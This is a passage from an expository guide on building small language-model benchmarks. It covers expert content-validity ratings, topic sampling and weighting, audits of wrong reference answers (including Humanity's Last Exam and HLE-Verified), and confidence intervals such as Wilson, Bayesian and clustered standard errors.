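Once the questions exist, outside experts can judge whether each one belongs in the set. A widely used method comes from C. H. Lawshe, an American industrial psychologist. By the early 1970s, civil rights law and several court cases had put pressure on US employers to show that their hiring tests matched the job, and Lawshe warned in 1975 that the courts would define good evidence if psychologists didn't. In Lawshe's method, each expert rates each question as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio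 (CVR) is then

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who chose "essential". The ratio is 1 if all of them did, 0 if half did, and negative if fewer than half did. Suppose that nine experts rate NuclearQA's question about poison rods and eight call it essential. The ratio is (8 − 4.5) ÷ 4.5, or 0.78. With seven votes it would be 0.56.

Lawshe published a table of minimum values. For nine experts, the minimum is 0.78, so the question would pass with eight votes and fail with seven. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, point out that nobody had reported how to calculate these minimums. But the value for nine experts fits a simple test of chance. If all nine voted by coin toss, at least eight would choose "essential" about 2% of the time, and at least seven would about 9% of the time. The table's limit of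 5% falls between the two. This is a low bar, since experts should agree more often than chance would produce.

The content validity index is the share of experts who rate a question as relevant. For *QISCIT* (2025), a test of people's understanding of quantum information science, 11 experts rated each question from 1 to 4 in two rounds. A question needed a 3 or 4 from at least 78% of them, or nine of the 11.

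A team that reports one index for a whole question set should explain how it combined the experts' ratings. *The content validity index* (2006) found that nurse researchers used two methods, and that readers could not always tell which. Some averaged the share of experts who rated each question relevant, while others reported the share of questions that every expert rated relevant. If 10 of 11 experts rate each of 100 questions relevant, the first method gives 0.91 and the second gives 0.

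Individual ratings are also noisy. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can support second-language teaching, collected 1,447 ratings from 221 practitioners. Between 27 and 33% of the variation arose because some raters were consistently stricter than others. *L2-Bench* concluded that averages over whole areas of competence were more informative than results for single questions. With only 100 questions, a small team can limit this problem by having the same experts rate every question.

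The main limitation of these ratings is that they apply only to questions already written. If all 100 questions were about reactor physics, nine experts could rate every one essential, giving the set a perfect ratio even though it had no questions on radioactive waste. A panel should therefore also review the test plan, preferably before seeing the questions, and name any missing topics.

### Choosing the questions for each topic

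Drawing questions at random from a full list, such as the question banks for the reactor operators' exam, favours no topic, but a small draw can easily miss one. If a topic makes up 2% of a field, a draw of 100 questions has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing it. If the field has ten topics of that size, the chance of missing at least one is 77%. A team would have to draw 149 questions to bring the chance of missing a single 2% topic below 5%.

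Stratified sampling removes this risk. The team divides the list into topics and draws a fixed number of questions from each, such as two from a topic that makes up 2% of the field. The draw within each topic is still random, so the team's preferences don't affect which questions are chosen.

Specialists who write their own questions have no list to sample from, so the best they can usually do is targeted sampling, in which they define the field and then choose questions for its different parts. Writing to a test plan is one way to do this. It ensures that every planned topic appears, but the specialists still choose what to ask within each part of the plan, and they may prefer facts that are easy to state and mark.

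Convenience sampling means using whatever is at hand, such as an old exam. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME mathematics competition. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

### What benchmark makers do

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how benchmark makers choose their questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Of these benchmarks, 43.3% contained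 at least some hand-written items, and many used more than one sampling method.

| Sampling method | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion (every item that meets set rules) | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

The table has two figures for convenience sampling because the paper is inconsistent. Its results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. Its recommendations give the total as 27.0%.

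The rest of the table fits 39.3% better than 27.0%. The "used alone" column adds up to 47.6%, so the other 52.4% of benchmarks presumably combined two or more methods. Each of these is counted at least twice in the "used at all" column, so that column's total should be at least 104.8 points higher. The difference is 110.2 points if the convenience total is 39.3%, but 97.9 if it is 27.0%. The lower total is still possible if the reviewers recorded no method, or some other method, for a few benchmarks.

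All these shares are rough. Pairs of reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their answers on sampling method overlapped by only 38% on average, one of the lowest levels of agreement in the review. Bean and colleagues also note that their search may have missed benchmarks from specialist journals and conferences, which probably publish many small hand-made sets.

The review found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers had no help in judging whether one model's lead over another was more than luck.

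### Getting the proportions right

A set can include every topic and still give a misleading total. Suppose a field has two topics and 80% of users' questions are about the first. A model answers 80% of questions on the first topic correctly and 40% on the second. If the set has 50 questions on each, the model scores 60%. Weighting the topics by use gives 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40, or 72%, which is how often users will get a right answer.

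The proportions can change a reported gain even more. Suppose the running example's 100 questions are split evenly between these two topics, and the original model gets 38 of 50 right on the common topic and 24 of 50 on the rare one, for a total of 62. The adapted model gets eight more right, which the abstract would report as a gain of 8 points whichever topic they came from. If all eight are on the rare topic, the score weighted by use rises from 70.4% to 73.6%, a gain of 3.2 points. If all eight are on the common topic, it rises to 83.2%, a gain of 12.8 points.

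The team can correct this without rewriting its questions by calculating a score for each topic and weighting the scores by the topics' shares of use. However, a score based on five questions moves by 20 points with every answer. The team should choose the weights before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick the ones that favour its own model.

Frequency of use isn't always the right weight. Reactor operators rarely face an emergency, but a test of operators should give emergencies more weight than their share of working hours would suggest. If a team has good reasons for two different weightings, it can report a total score for each.

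Bean and colleagues argue that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one if its makers sample better. The two-topic example supports them, because adding questions reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a wrong mix of topics. Ten thousand questions split evenly between the topics would put the model's score very close to 60%, 12 points below the 72% that users experience. A hundred questions split 80 to 20 would almost always give a score closer to 72%.

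Chen and colleagues found some experimental support for using a small question set in place of a large one. They tested five models on 24,591 questions and on 424 chosen to spread evenly over the texts, and the models ranked in the same order on both sets. However, the two weakest models scored about 30% lower on the small set, in relative terms. Some of the models were also so far apart that almost any selection of questions would have ranked them correctly.

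The argument applies only to well-sampled sets. Chen and colleagues could choose their 424 questions from thousands, while people writing a set by hand have to rely on their plan, their judgement and a panel to point out gaps. They also have to decide how finely to divide the field. A hundred questions can cover ten topics with ten questions each, or fifty topics with two each. Ten broad topics are usually better, because two questions are weak evidence of what a model knows about a topic.

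## How are the reference answers checked, and what do wrong ones do to a score?

A question set can represent its field well and still give misleading scores if some of its reference answers are wrong. Even official exams can have such errors. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 models an exam that a US teachers' council produced in 2011 for high school statistics students. The official key was wrong for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions. One of the wrong answers listed three sampling methods with the first two in the wrong order. A model that answered both questions correctly would have lost 8 percentage points.

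### Answering again without the key

In the standard check, a second expert answers every question without seeing the author's answer. This takes longer than reading through the author's answers, but a reader can easily accept a wrong answer that is plausible and confidently explained. An expert who has to work out the answer is also more likely to notice that the question lacks a necessary detail. The question stays in the set if the two experts agree. Otherwise, a third expert decides who is right, and the team corrects the answer, rewords the question or drops the question.

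The developers of Alice AI followed this procedure for their medical and legal sets. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, they collected answers to real users' queries from several models, including other companies' models. Experts looked for factual mistakes in those answers and wrote questions about them. The blind second answers and the third expert's review led to corrections in about 20% of cases, often because the question was ambiguous or left out a condition. For example, a question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol needs to give the patient's age and weight to have a single answer.

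Without the check, a fifth of the questions would have been faulty, which is a lot compared with the score differences that such sets have to measure. The new Alice AI model scored 63.6% on the medical set and 49.6% on the legal one, only 3.7 and 3.1 points more than its predecessor.

The procedure misses a wrong answer when the second expert makes the same mistake as the author. Suppose 10 of 100 reference answers are wrong. The second expert makes the same mistake as the author on three of those ten questions, and also gets nine of the other 90 wrong. The two then disagree on 16 questions. The third expert finds that the author was wrong on seven of them and the second expert on nine. The team corrects the seven, but the other three wrong answers remain, and nobody has a reason to recheck them because the first two experts agreed.

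### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of questions on which two experts give the same answer, which is 84% in this example. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that guessing alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with four options, two people who guess at random agree 25% of the time. An observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.79. On short-answer questions, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa is almost the same as the observed agreement.

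The difference between raw agreement and kappa matters more when the experts see the reference answers and only vote on whether each is right. Suppose two experts each approve 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 84. Two people who each approved 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.11. Each expert rejected ten answers, but only two of those were the same, so they hardly agree about which answers are wrong despite 84% raw agreement. A team should therefore publish the number of disagreements and how it handled them, along with any summary figure.

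Neither measure can detect a mistake that the experts share. Two people trained on the same textbook may have learned the same outdated fact. Experts are also good at guessing what an author meant. A second physicist would probably answer NuclearQA's question about pair production with "electron and positron" and not notice that the wording also allows "two photons". On a multiple-choice question, an expert can rule out three options and choose the fourth without checking that it is correct.

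It helps to choose a second expert who trained somewhere else. Besides answering each question, that expert can note a source and say whether a competent colleague could defend a different answer.

### BioEVAL's audit of its easiest and hardest questions

Before the models took BioEVAL, the bioengineering benchmark, the head of each research group reviewed the group's own questions, and the coordinating team reviewed the whole collection. Groups were also supposed to check each other's questions, but this was not done for the whole set. After 21 models had answered all 380 multiple-choice questions, Ye and colleagues audited 40 of them. Twenty were the questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, three at most. All 21 models had answered the other 20 correctly.

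Ye and colleagues shuffled the 40 questions together and didn't tell the reviewers how the models had done. Reviewers who knew that every model had failed a question might have looked for faults in it. Experts from 17 groups voted to keep, revise or remove the questions in their own areas. They cast 231 votes, with a median of five per question. Consensus required at least three votes and a two-thirds majority, and questions that split the panel went back for revision.

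| Panel's decision | 20 hardest questions | 20 easiest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 | 15 |
| Revise | 14 | 5 |
| Remove | 2 | 0 |

The panel wanted changes to 16 of the hardest questions but only 5 of the easiest. If difficulty were unrelated to faults, a difference this large would occur in about one in 800 such audits. The reviewers objected to ambiguous wording, vague superlatives such as "least important", and questions with more than one defensible answer. So for most of the questions that nearly all the models got wrong, a fault in the question was at least part of the reason.

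Not all of these 21 questions have wrong reference answers, since a split vote was enough to send one back. The reviewers came from the groups that had contributed the questions, and may have known who wrote what. On the other hand, Ye and colleagues counted a reviewer who returned an answer without comment as voting to keep the question, which may have hidden some doubts.

The five faulty questions among the easiest are perhaps the more worrying, because every model had matched their reference answers and the scores would not have raised suspicion. Models can evidently guess the intended meaning of an unclear question, as a second expert can.

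### The questions that nobody audited

Ye and colleagues withheld the 21 questions and recalculated all scores on the remaining 359, using the answers they already had. The audit had covered only 19 of those 359. The other 340 included eight of the ten questions that only three models had answered correctly, because the audit had room for just two.

The audit gives no error rate for these 340 questions, because it covered only the two extremes of difficulty. Selection within those extremes wasn't random either. When there were more candidates than places, Ye and colleagues took the questions with the lowest identification numbers, which followed the alphabetical order of the laboratories. Five of the easiest 20 questions needed changes. If the unaudited questions were equally good, about 85 of them would need changes. But 20 questions is a small sample, and the true share among easy questions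 could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

Withholding the 21 questions also raised nearly every model's score, because hardly any model had answered 16 of them correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, correctly answered 323 of the remaining 359 questions (90%) and all five of the easy questions that were withheld. On the 16 hard ones, the 21 models had at most 48 correct answers between them, an average of just over two each. If Gemini had two, it scored 330 out of 380, or 86.8%, and withholding the questions raised its score by about 3 points. By the same calculation, a model that scored 60% on the remaining questions gained about 1.5 points, and one that scored less than a third lost a little.

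The higher scores may well be fairer, since the withheld questions had faults. But reviewers who mainly check the questions models fail will mostly find faults that unfairly lower scores, and will miss many that raise them.

A team that rechecks only its own model's failures can bias a comparison in that model's favor. In the running example, suppose the team rechecks the 30 questions the adapted model got wrong and finds that it was right on three. Its score rises from 70 to 73. The original model failed 38 questions, and it may have been right on some that the team never rechecked. The team should recheck every question that either model failed, and the checker shouldn't know which model gave which answer. Rechecking all 100 is better still.

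### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known dispute about wrong reference answers concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI made it and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They offered $500,000 in prizes and received questions from nearly 1,000 experts. They accepted only questions that leading models failed, which also lets in questions whose reference answers are wrong. About 13,000 questions met this condition and went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject.

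The reviewers did not have to answer the questions blind. They spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. The audit combined human review with AI analysis and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of this artificial element, and it may not be a gas.

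Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who made the test, responded with their own review in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. They added that such rates are normal for difficult material, since physicians often disagree about complex health questions.

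The choice of rule does explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%, but the argument about physicians is weaker. The makers asked contributors for questions with unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. A question that divides the experts doesn't meet that standard, even if its reference answer is right.

### HLE-Verified

The following year, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions (*HLE-Verified*, 2026). Outside experts judged the question, the reference answer and the explanation separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Staff experts then weighed the evidence. If a question looked repairable, two outside teams each proposed a correction, and the staff experts chose one or combined them.

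| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

More than a quarter of the exam had correct answers, because the revised group includes questions where only the explanation was faulty, which doesn't affect scores. For the uncertain group, the checkers could not settle whether the question and answer were sound, which was common in engineering and the humanities.

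Other corrections did change the answer. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements and asked where the damage was. The original reference answer was the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, the part of the brainstem where the nerve begins.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. They also reported separate scores for the questions whose wording or reference answer they had changed.

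| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. The models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, and GPT-5.2 overtook it on the changed questions alone.

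The gains also allow a better estimate of how many questions had faults that affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 on the whole exam. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the exam's text-only questions. Most of the other models' results give nearly the same share.

Some of the improvement may be circular. Models helped find the suspect questions and suggest repairs, so the new reference answers may lean towards the answers models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

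### Finding suspect questions with statistics

Researchers have also looked for ways to choose which questions experts should check first. The easiest is to start with the questions that almost every model fails. McGee and colleagues found their two wrong reference answers by rechecking questions that at most one of the 15 models had answered correctly. Other questions on that list were sound but hard, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen. A reference answer is even more suspect when most models agree on a different one.

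Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a formal test. Item response theory comes from educational testing, and it estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its usual assumption is that abler test takers are more likely to give the reference answer. When the reference answer is wrong, the pattern reverses, because the better models give the right answer and lose the mark. Land and Bikel describe each question with a curve:

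chance of a match = floor + (ceiling − floor) × S(sharpness × (ability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor applies to the weakest models and the ceiling to the strongest, and the sharpness sets how abruptly the chance changes between them. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. A question is suspect if the second curve fits better, because that means even an extremely able model would not give the reference answer.

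They applied the test to 114 models' answers to about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, after weighing the opinions of several strong models, judged the reference answers wrong in 95% of the 200 most suspect questions. But the test had flagged those questions because strong models rejected the reference answers, so neither step would catch a mistake that all the strong models share.

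A team with a small question set won't have answers from 114 models, but it can get most of the benefit from ranking questions by how many of the ten best models gave an answer different from the reference. Land and Bikel also tried this simpler method, and 91.5% of the 200 top-ranked questions had wrong reference answers.

These figures describe precision, the share of flagged questions that are really faulty. A team that wants a clean set also needs high recall, the share of faulty questions that the method flags. Land and Bikel's test flagged 874 questions, of which 81%, or about 710, had wrong or debatable reference answers. Another 3% of the questions it didn't flag, or about 550, had the same problem, so the test missed roughly four in ten of the faulty questions.

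Recall was even lower for a method that Song and Park (2026) tested on three small open models in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*. They replaced the wrong options of multiple-choice questions with city names. If a model still doesn't choose the reference answer, the question may be faulty. They tried this on 373 MMLU questions that experts had already rechecked, nine of which had known faults. The method flagged two questions, both faulty, for a recall of 22%. When they added a language model that looked for unclear wording, the two methods together flagged 11 questions, including four of the nine faulty ones.

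These percentages are rough because there were only nine known faults. The city names also caused false alarms. Across four benchmarks, Song and Park reviewed 30 questions that the models still failed, and the city names caused 21 of the failures. For instance, if a question asks which of four things is not a mammal, Lisbon is a correct answer. Screening can help experts decide which questions to check first, but a set that passes it may still have many wrong answers.

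### From wrong answers to a wrong score

The damage to a score depends on how many reference answers are wrong and how often a model happens to agree with them. Let e be the share of wrong reference answers, a the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m the chance that its answer matches a wrong reference answer. The model earns marks in two ways, so

recorded accuracy = (1 − e)a + e·m

If 10% of a set's reference answers are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% that matches 5% of those wrong answers will score 86% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 5). It appears to make 14 mistakes per 100 questions, but about two thirds of them come from the wrong reference answers. A perfect model would score 90%, and a model can score higher than that only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the reference.

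The results for Humanity's Last Exam give a rough idea of m on very hard questions. Before the revision, the models matched the reference answers on 8% to 20% of the questions that Zhai and colleagues later changed. The estimate is rough because some of those questions had correct reference answers but faulty wording.

For a comparison of two models, the formula becomes

recorded gain = (1 − e) × true gain + e × (difference in m)

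If two models match the wrong reference answers equally often, those errors only shrink the measured gain of one model over the other. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a true gain of 8 points shows up as 7.2.

But adaptation can change m. Suppose the authors took their answers from a handbook with some errors, and the team trained the adapted model on the same handbook. If the adapted model matches half of the wrong answers and the original model matches 5%, the difference adds 4.5 points to the recorded gain. More than half of the running example's 8-point gain could then come from training the model on the handbook's mistakes.

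Land and Bikel examined several reward models, which rate the answers of other models. One, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the reference answers that the test had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suspect that Skywork-Reward V2's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them.

### What a clean audit can rule out

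A team may prefer to audit a random sample of its questions. Suppose an expert checks 30 and finds no errors. If a share e of all the reference answers is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of them is (1 − e)³⁰, which is 4.2% for an error rate of 10% and 5% for a rate of 9.5%. The usual standard rejects only error rates that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the true rate could still be almost 10%. A common rule of thumb estimates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of questions checked. To bring the limit down to 2%, the expert would have to find no errors in about 150 questions.

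The calculation assumes a large set. If the 30 questions come from a set of 100, as many as eight of the other 70 could have wrong answers. It also assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert misses three in ten errors, the limit for a large set rises from 9.5% to 13.6%.

With 100 questions, checking them all makes more sense. If an expert takes 15 minutes to answer each one blind, the remaining 70 will take another 17.5 hours.

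## How precise is one score on a small set?

The adapted model in the running example got 70 of 100 questions right. On another 100 questions from the same field, it might easily have got 66 or 75. The standard error estimates how large such differences tend to be.

### The standard error

Suppose a marker gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p be the model's true accuracy, the share it would get right over the whole pool of possible questions. A right answer, which has probability p, lies 1 − p from the average. A wrong one lies p from it. The average squared distance, or variance, is

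p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one that comes from chance:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Because p is unknown, the measured score usually takes its place. For the adapted model, this gives √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

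By the central limit theorem, scores on many sets of the same size will form a bell curve around the true accuracy if each set is large enough. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. A confidence interval is a range around a score, built so that a stated share of such ranges contain the true value. The usual 95% interval here extends 1.96 × 4.6, or 9 points, either way, from 61% to 79%. For the original model, which scored 62%, the range is 52% to 72%. The overlap between the two ranges doesn't show whether the 8-point gain is real, because both models answered the same questions and a direct comparison can take that into account.

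Adding questions narrows the margin of error slowly because n is under a square root. The team would need 400 questions to halve the 9-point margin and about 8,000 to reduce it to 1 point. With 25 questions, the margin would be 18 points either way.

The formula applies only to answers marked right or wrong. For partial marks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used the right-or-wrong formula for partial marks too, which tends to make the ranges too wide.

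The formula also treats the questions as independent random draws from the pool, which hand-written questions are not. The 9 points account only for luck in which questions came up, not for missing topics or wrong reference answers.

### Where the usual interval breaks down

If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, p(1 − p) is zero, and so is the standard error. The usual interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't prove that the model never makes a mistake. If it gets 9 out of 10 right, the interval runs from 71% to 109%. The upper limit is above 100% for any score from 17 to 19 on a 20-question set, or from 97 to 99 on a 100-question set. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from the LangChain tool-use test and from an AIME exam paper.

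The usual interval can be wrong even when its limits are possible, because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed score, which luck may have pushed up or down. If a model's true accuracy is 70% and it happens to get 9 out of 10 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of 9.5 points instead of the correct 14.5. The interval is then too narrow and centred too high.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same problem. A program draws new sets of marks at random from the model's marks, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average varies. If the model answered all 20 questions correctly, every new set also averages 100%, so the range again has no width.

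### The Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the problem by giving each possible true accuracy its own standard error. It contains every accuracy that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured score. If the true accuracy were 60.4%, the standard error on 100 questions would be 4.9 points, and a score of 70% would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors above it. If it were 78.1%, the standard error would be 4.1 points, and 70% would lie exactly 1.96 below. Those are the two limits. Solving for them in general gives

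centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

where p is now the measured score and z is 1.96. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives a simple way to understand the centre. It is the score the model would have if somebody added about four imaginary questions, half of them right and half wrong. For the adapted model, that moves the centre from 70% to 69.3%. With only ten questions, four imaginary ones have much more influence.

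The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each true accuracy was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After the test, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1:

true accuracy ~ Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong)

For the adapted model this is Beta(71, 31), and the middle 95% of the curve runs from 60.4% to 78.1%. Given the prior, there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy lies in that range. The 95% in an ordinary confidence interval is how often, over many tests, the method would produce a range that contains the true accuracy, although people often interpret it as the chance that one particular range does.

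| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 61–79% | 60–78% | 60–78% |
| 62 of 100 | 52–72% | 52–71% | 52–71% |
| 7 of 10 | 42–98% | 40–89% | 39–89% |
| 9 of 10 | 71–109% | 60–98% | 59–98% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |

A perfect score on 20 questions is thus compatible with a true accuracy of 84%, or about one error in six answers.

Bayesian results depend on the prior, which is the standard objection to these methods. A team confident in its model could choose a prior worth 45 imaginary right answers and 5 wrong ones, which would move its estimate from 70% to 77% (115 out of 150). That is a good reason to use the uniform prior when reporting a benchmark score. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models whose true accuracies clustered around particular values, so that the uniform prior was wrong. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on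 very small sets, but the problem shrank quickly as the sets grew.

These intervals are most useful for scores on single topics. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) gives Wilson intervals for a model that answers questions about ship movements. The model got all seven questions on detecting anomalies right, with an interval of 65% to 100%. On movement analysis it scored 62%, which fits 8 right out of 13, with an interval of 36% to 82%. These scores are not enough to conclude that the model is better at anomalies. If the two topics were equally hard for it, all five wrong answers would still fall among the 13 movement questions about 8% of the time.

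### How often does each interval contain the true value?

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They then measured interval coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true accuracy. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh random numbers.

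The usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time on sets of 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to it even on the smallest sets. Clopper-Pearson intervals are guaranteed to contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than necessary.

The figure of 92.5% is an average over models of every ability, from very weak to nearly perfect. If all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all 101 scores from 0 to 100. The usual interval has no width at scores of 0 and 100, so it always misses the true accuracy there, and those two scores explain most of the shortfall. On three questions, half of all results are 0 or 3 right, so the usual interval's average coverage can't exceed 50%.

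For a model in the middle of the range, the usual interval does much better. The interval coverage for a given true accuracy follows directly from the probability of each possible number of right answers:

| Questions | True accuracy | Usual interval | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 95% | 94% |
| 100 | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| 10 | 70% | 84% | 92% |

Neither method's interval contains the true score exactly 95% of the time, because the number of right answers has to be whole. But the Wilson interval avoids the large errors that the usual interval makes when a model is very good or a topic has only ten questions.

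Miller recommends using the central limit theorem to compute standard errors when a set has a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the theorem for sets with thousands of questions and, like Miller, want every score to come with a measure of its uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks in Miller's examples have thousands of questions, but one, the programming test HumanEval, has 164. Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller about sets of that size and smaller. They decline to name a number of questions at which the theorem becomes safe, because it would depend on the case. They argue that the other methods are just as easy to apply and no worse on large sets, so there is little reason to take the risk.

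That argument is convincing, although the choice of method moves the limits for the running example's total score by only about one point. Later simulations also support it. Anglin tested sets of 10 to 250 items and found the usual interval and the basic bootstrap the least accurate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score on 15 to 100 items, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals on fewer than 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A team that followed this rule would not publish separate scores for topics with ten questions each. Readers would lose little, because they can learn little about what the model knows from a range of 40% to 89%.

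### Questions that share a source

All these intervals treat the answers as independent. But question writers often write several questions from one document, case or passage, and a model may get all of them right or all of them wrong depending on how well it understands that source. Five such questions then provide less information than five from different sources.

Suppose the running example's 100 questions came from 20 documents, five on each, and the adapted model got all five right on 14 documents and all five wrong on the other six. Its score is still 70%, but the team has only 20 independent observations. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or 10.2 points, so the 95% interval extends 20 points either way instead of 9.

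Most cases lie between this extreme and full independence. Miller gives a formula for them, borrowed from the social sciences:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average mark. The sum includes every such pair in every group, counted in both orders. Each product is positive if the model got both questions right or both wrong, and negative if it got only one right. If the marks within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving roughly the ordinary standard error.

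Miller applied the formula to the results of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. Two, DROP and RACE-H, ask several questions about each passage. The third, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
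| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The standard error on DROP was three times as large as it first appeared. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H lost little precision, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage.

When the groups are equal in size, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If each group has m questions and marks in the same group have a correlation of r, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the questions were independent. For 20 documents with five questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the score from these 100 questions is about as precise as one from 45 independent questions.

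Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that, on small sets, the clustered formula's intervals contained the true value too rarely, just as the usual intervals do. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy, scattered around the overall one, produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every size. The test favoured that model because they had generated the data from the same kind of model, but the Bayesian model still did well when they changed the distribution of true accuracies.

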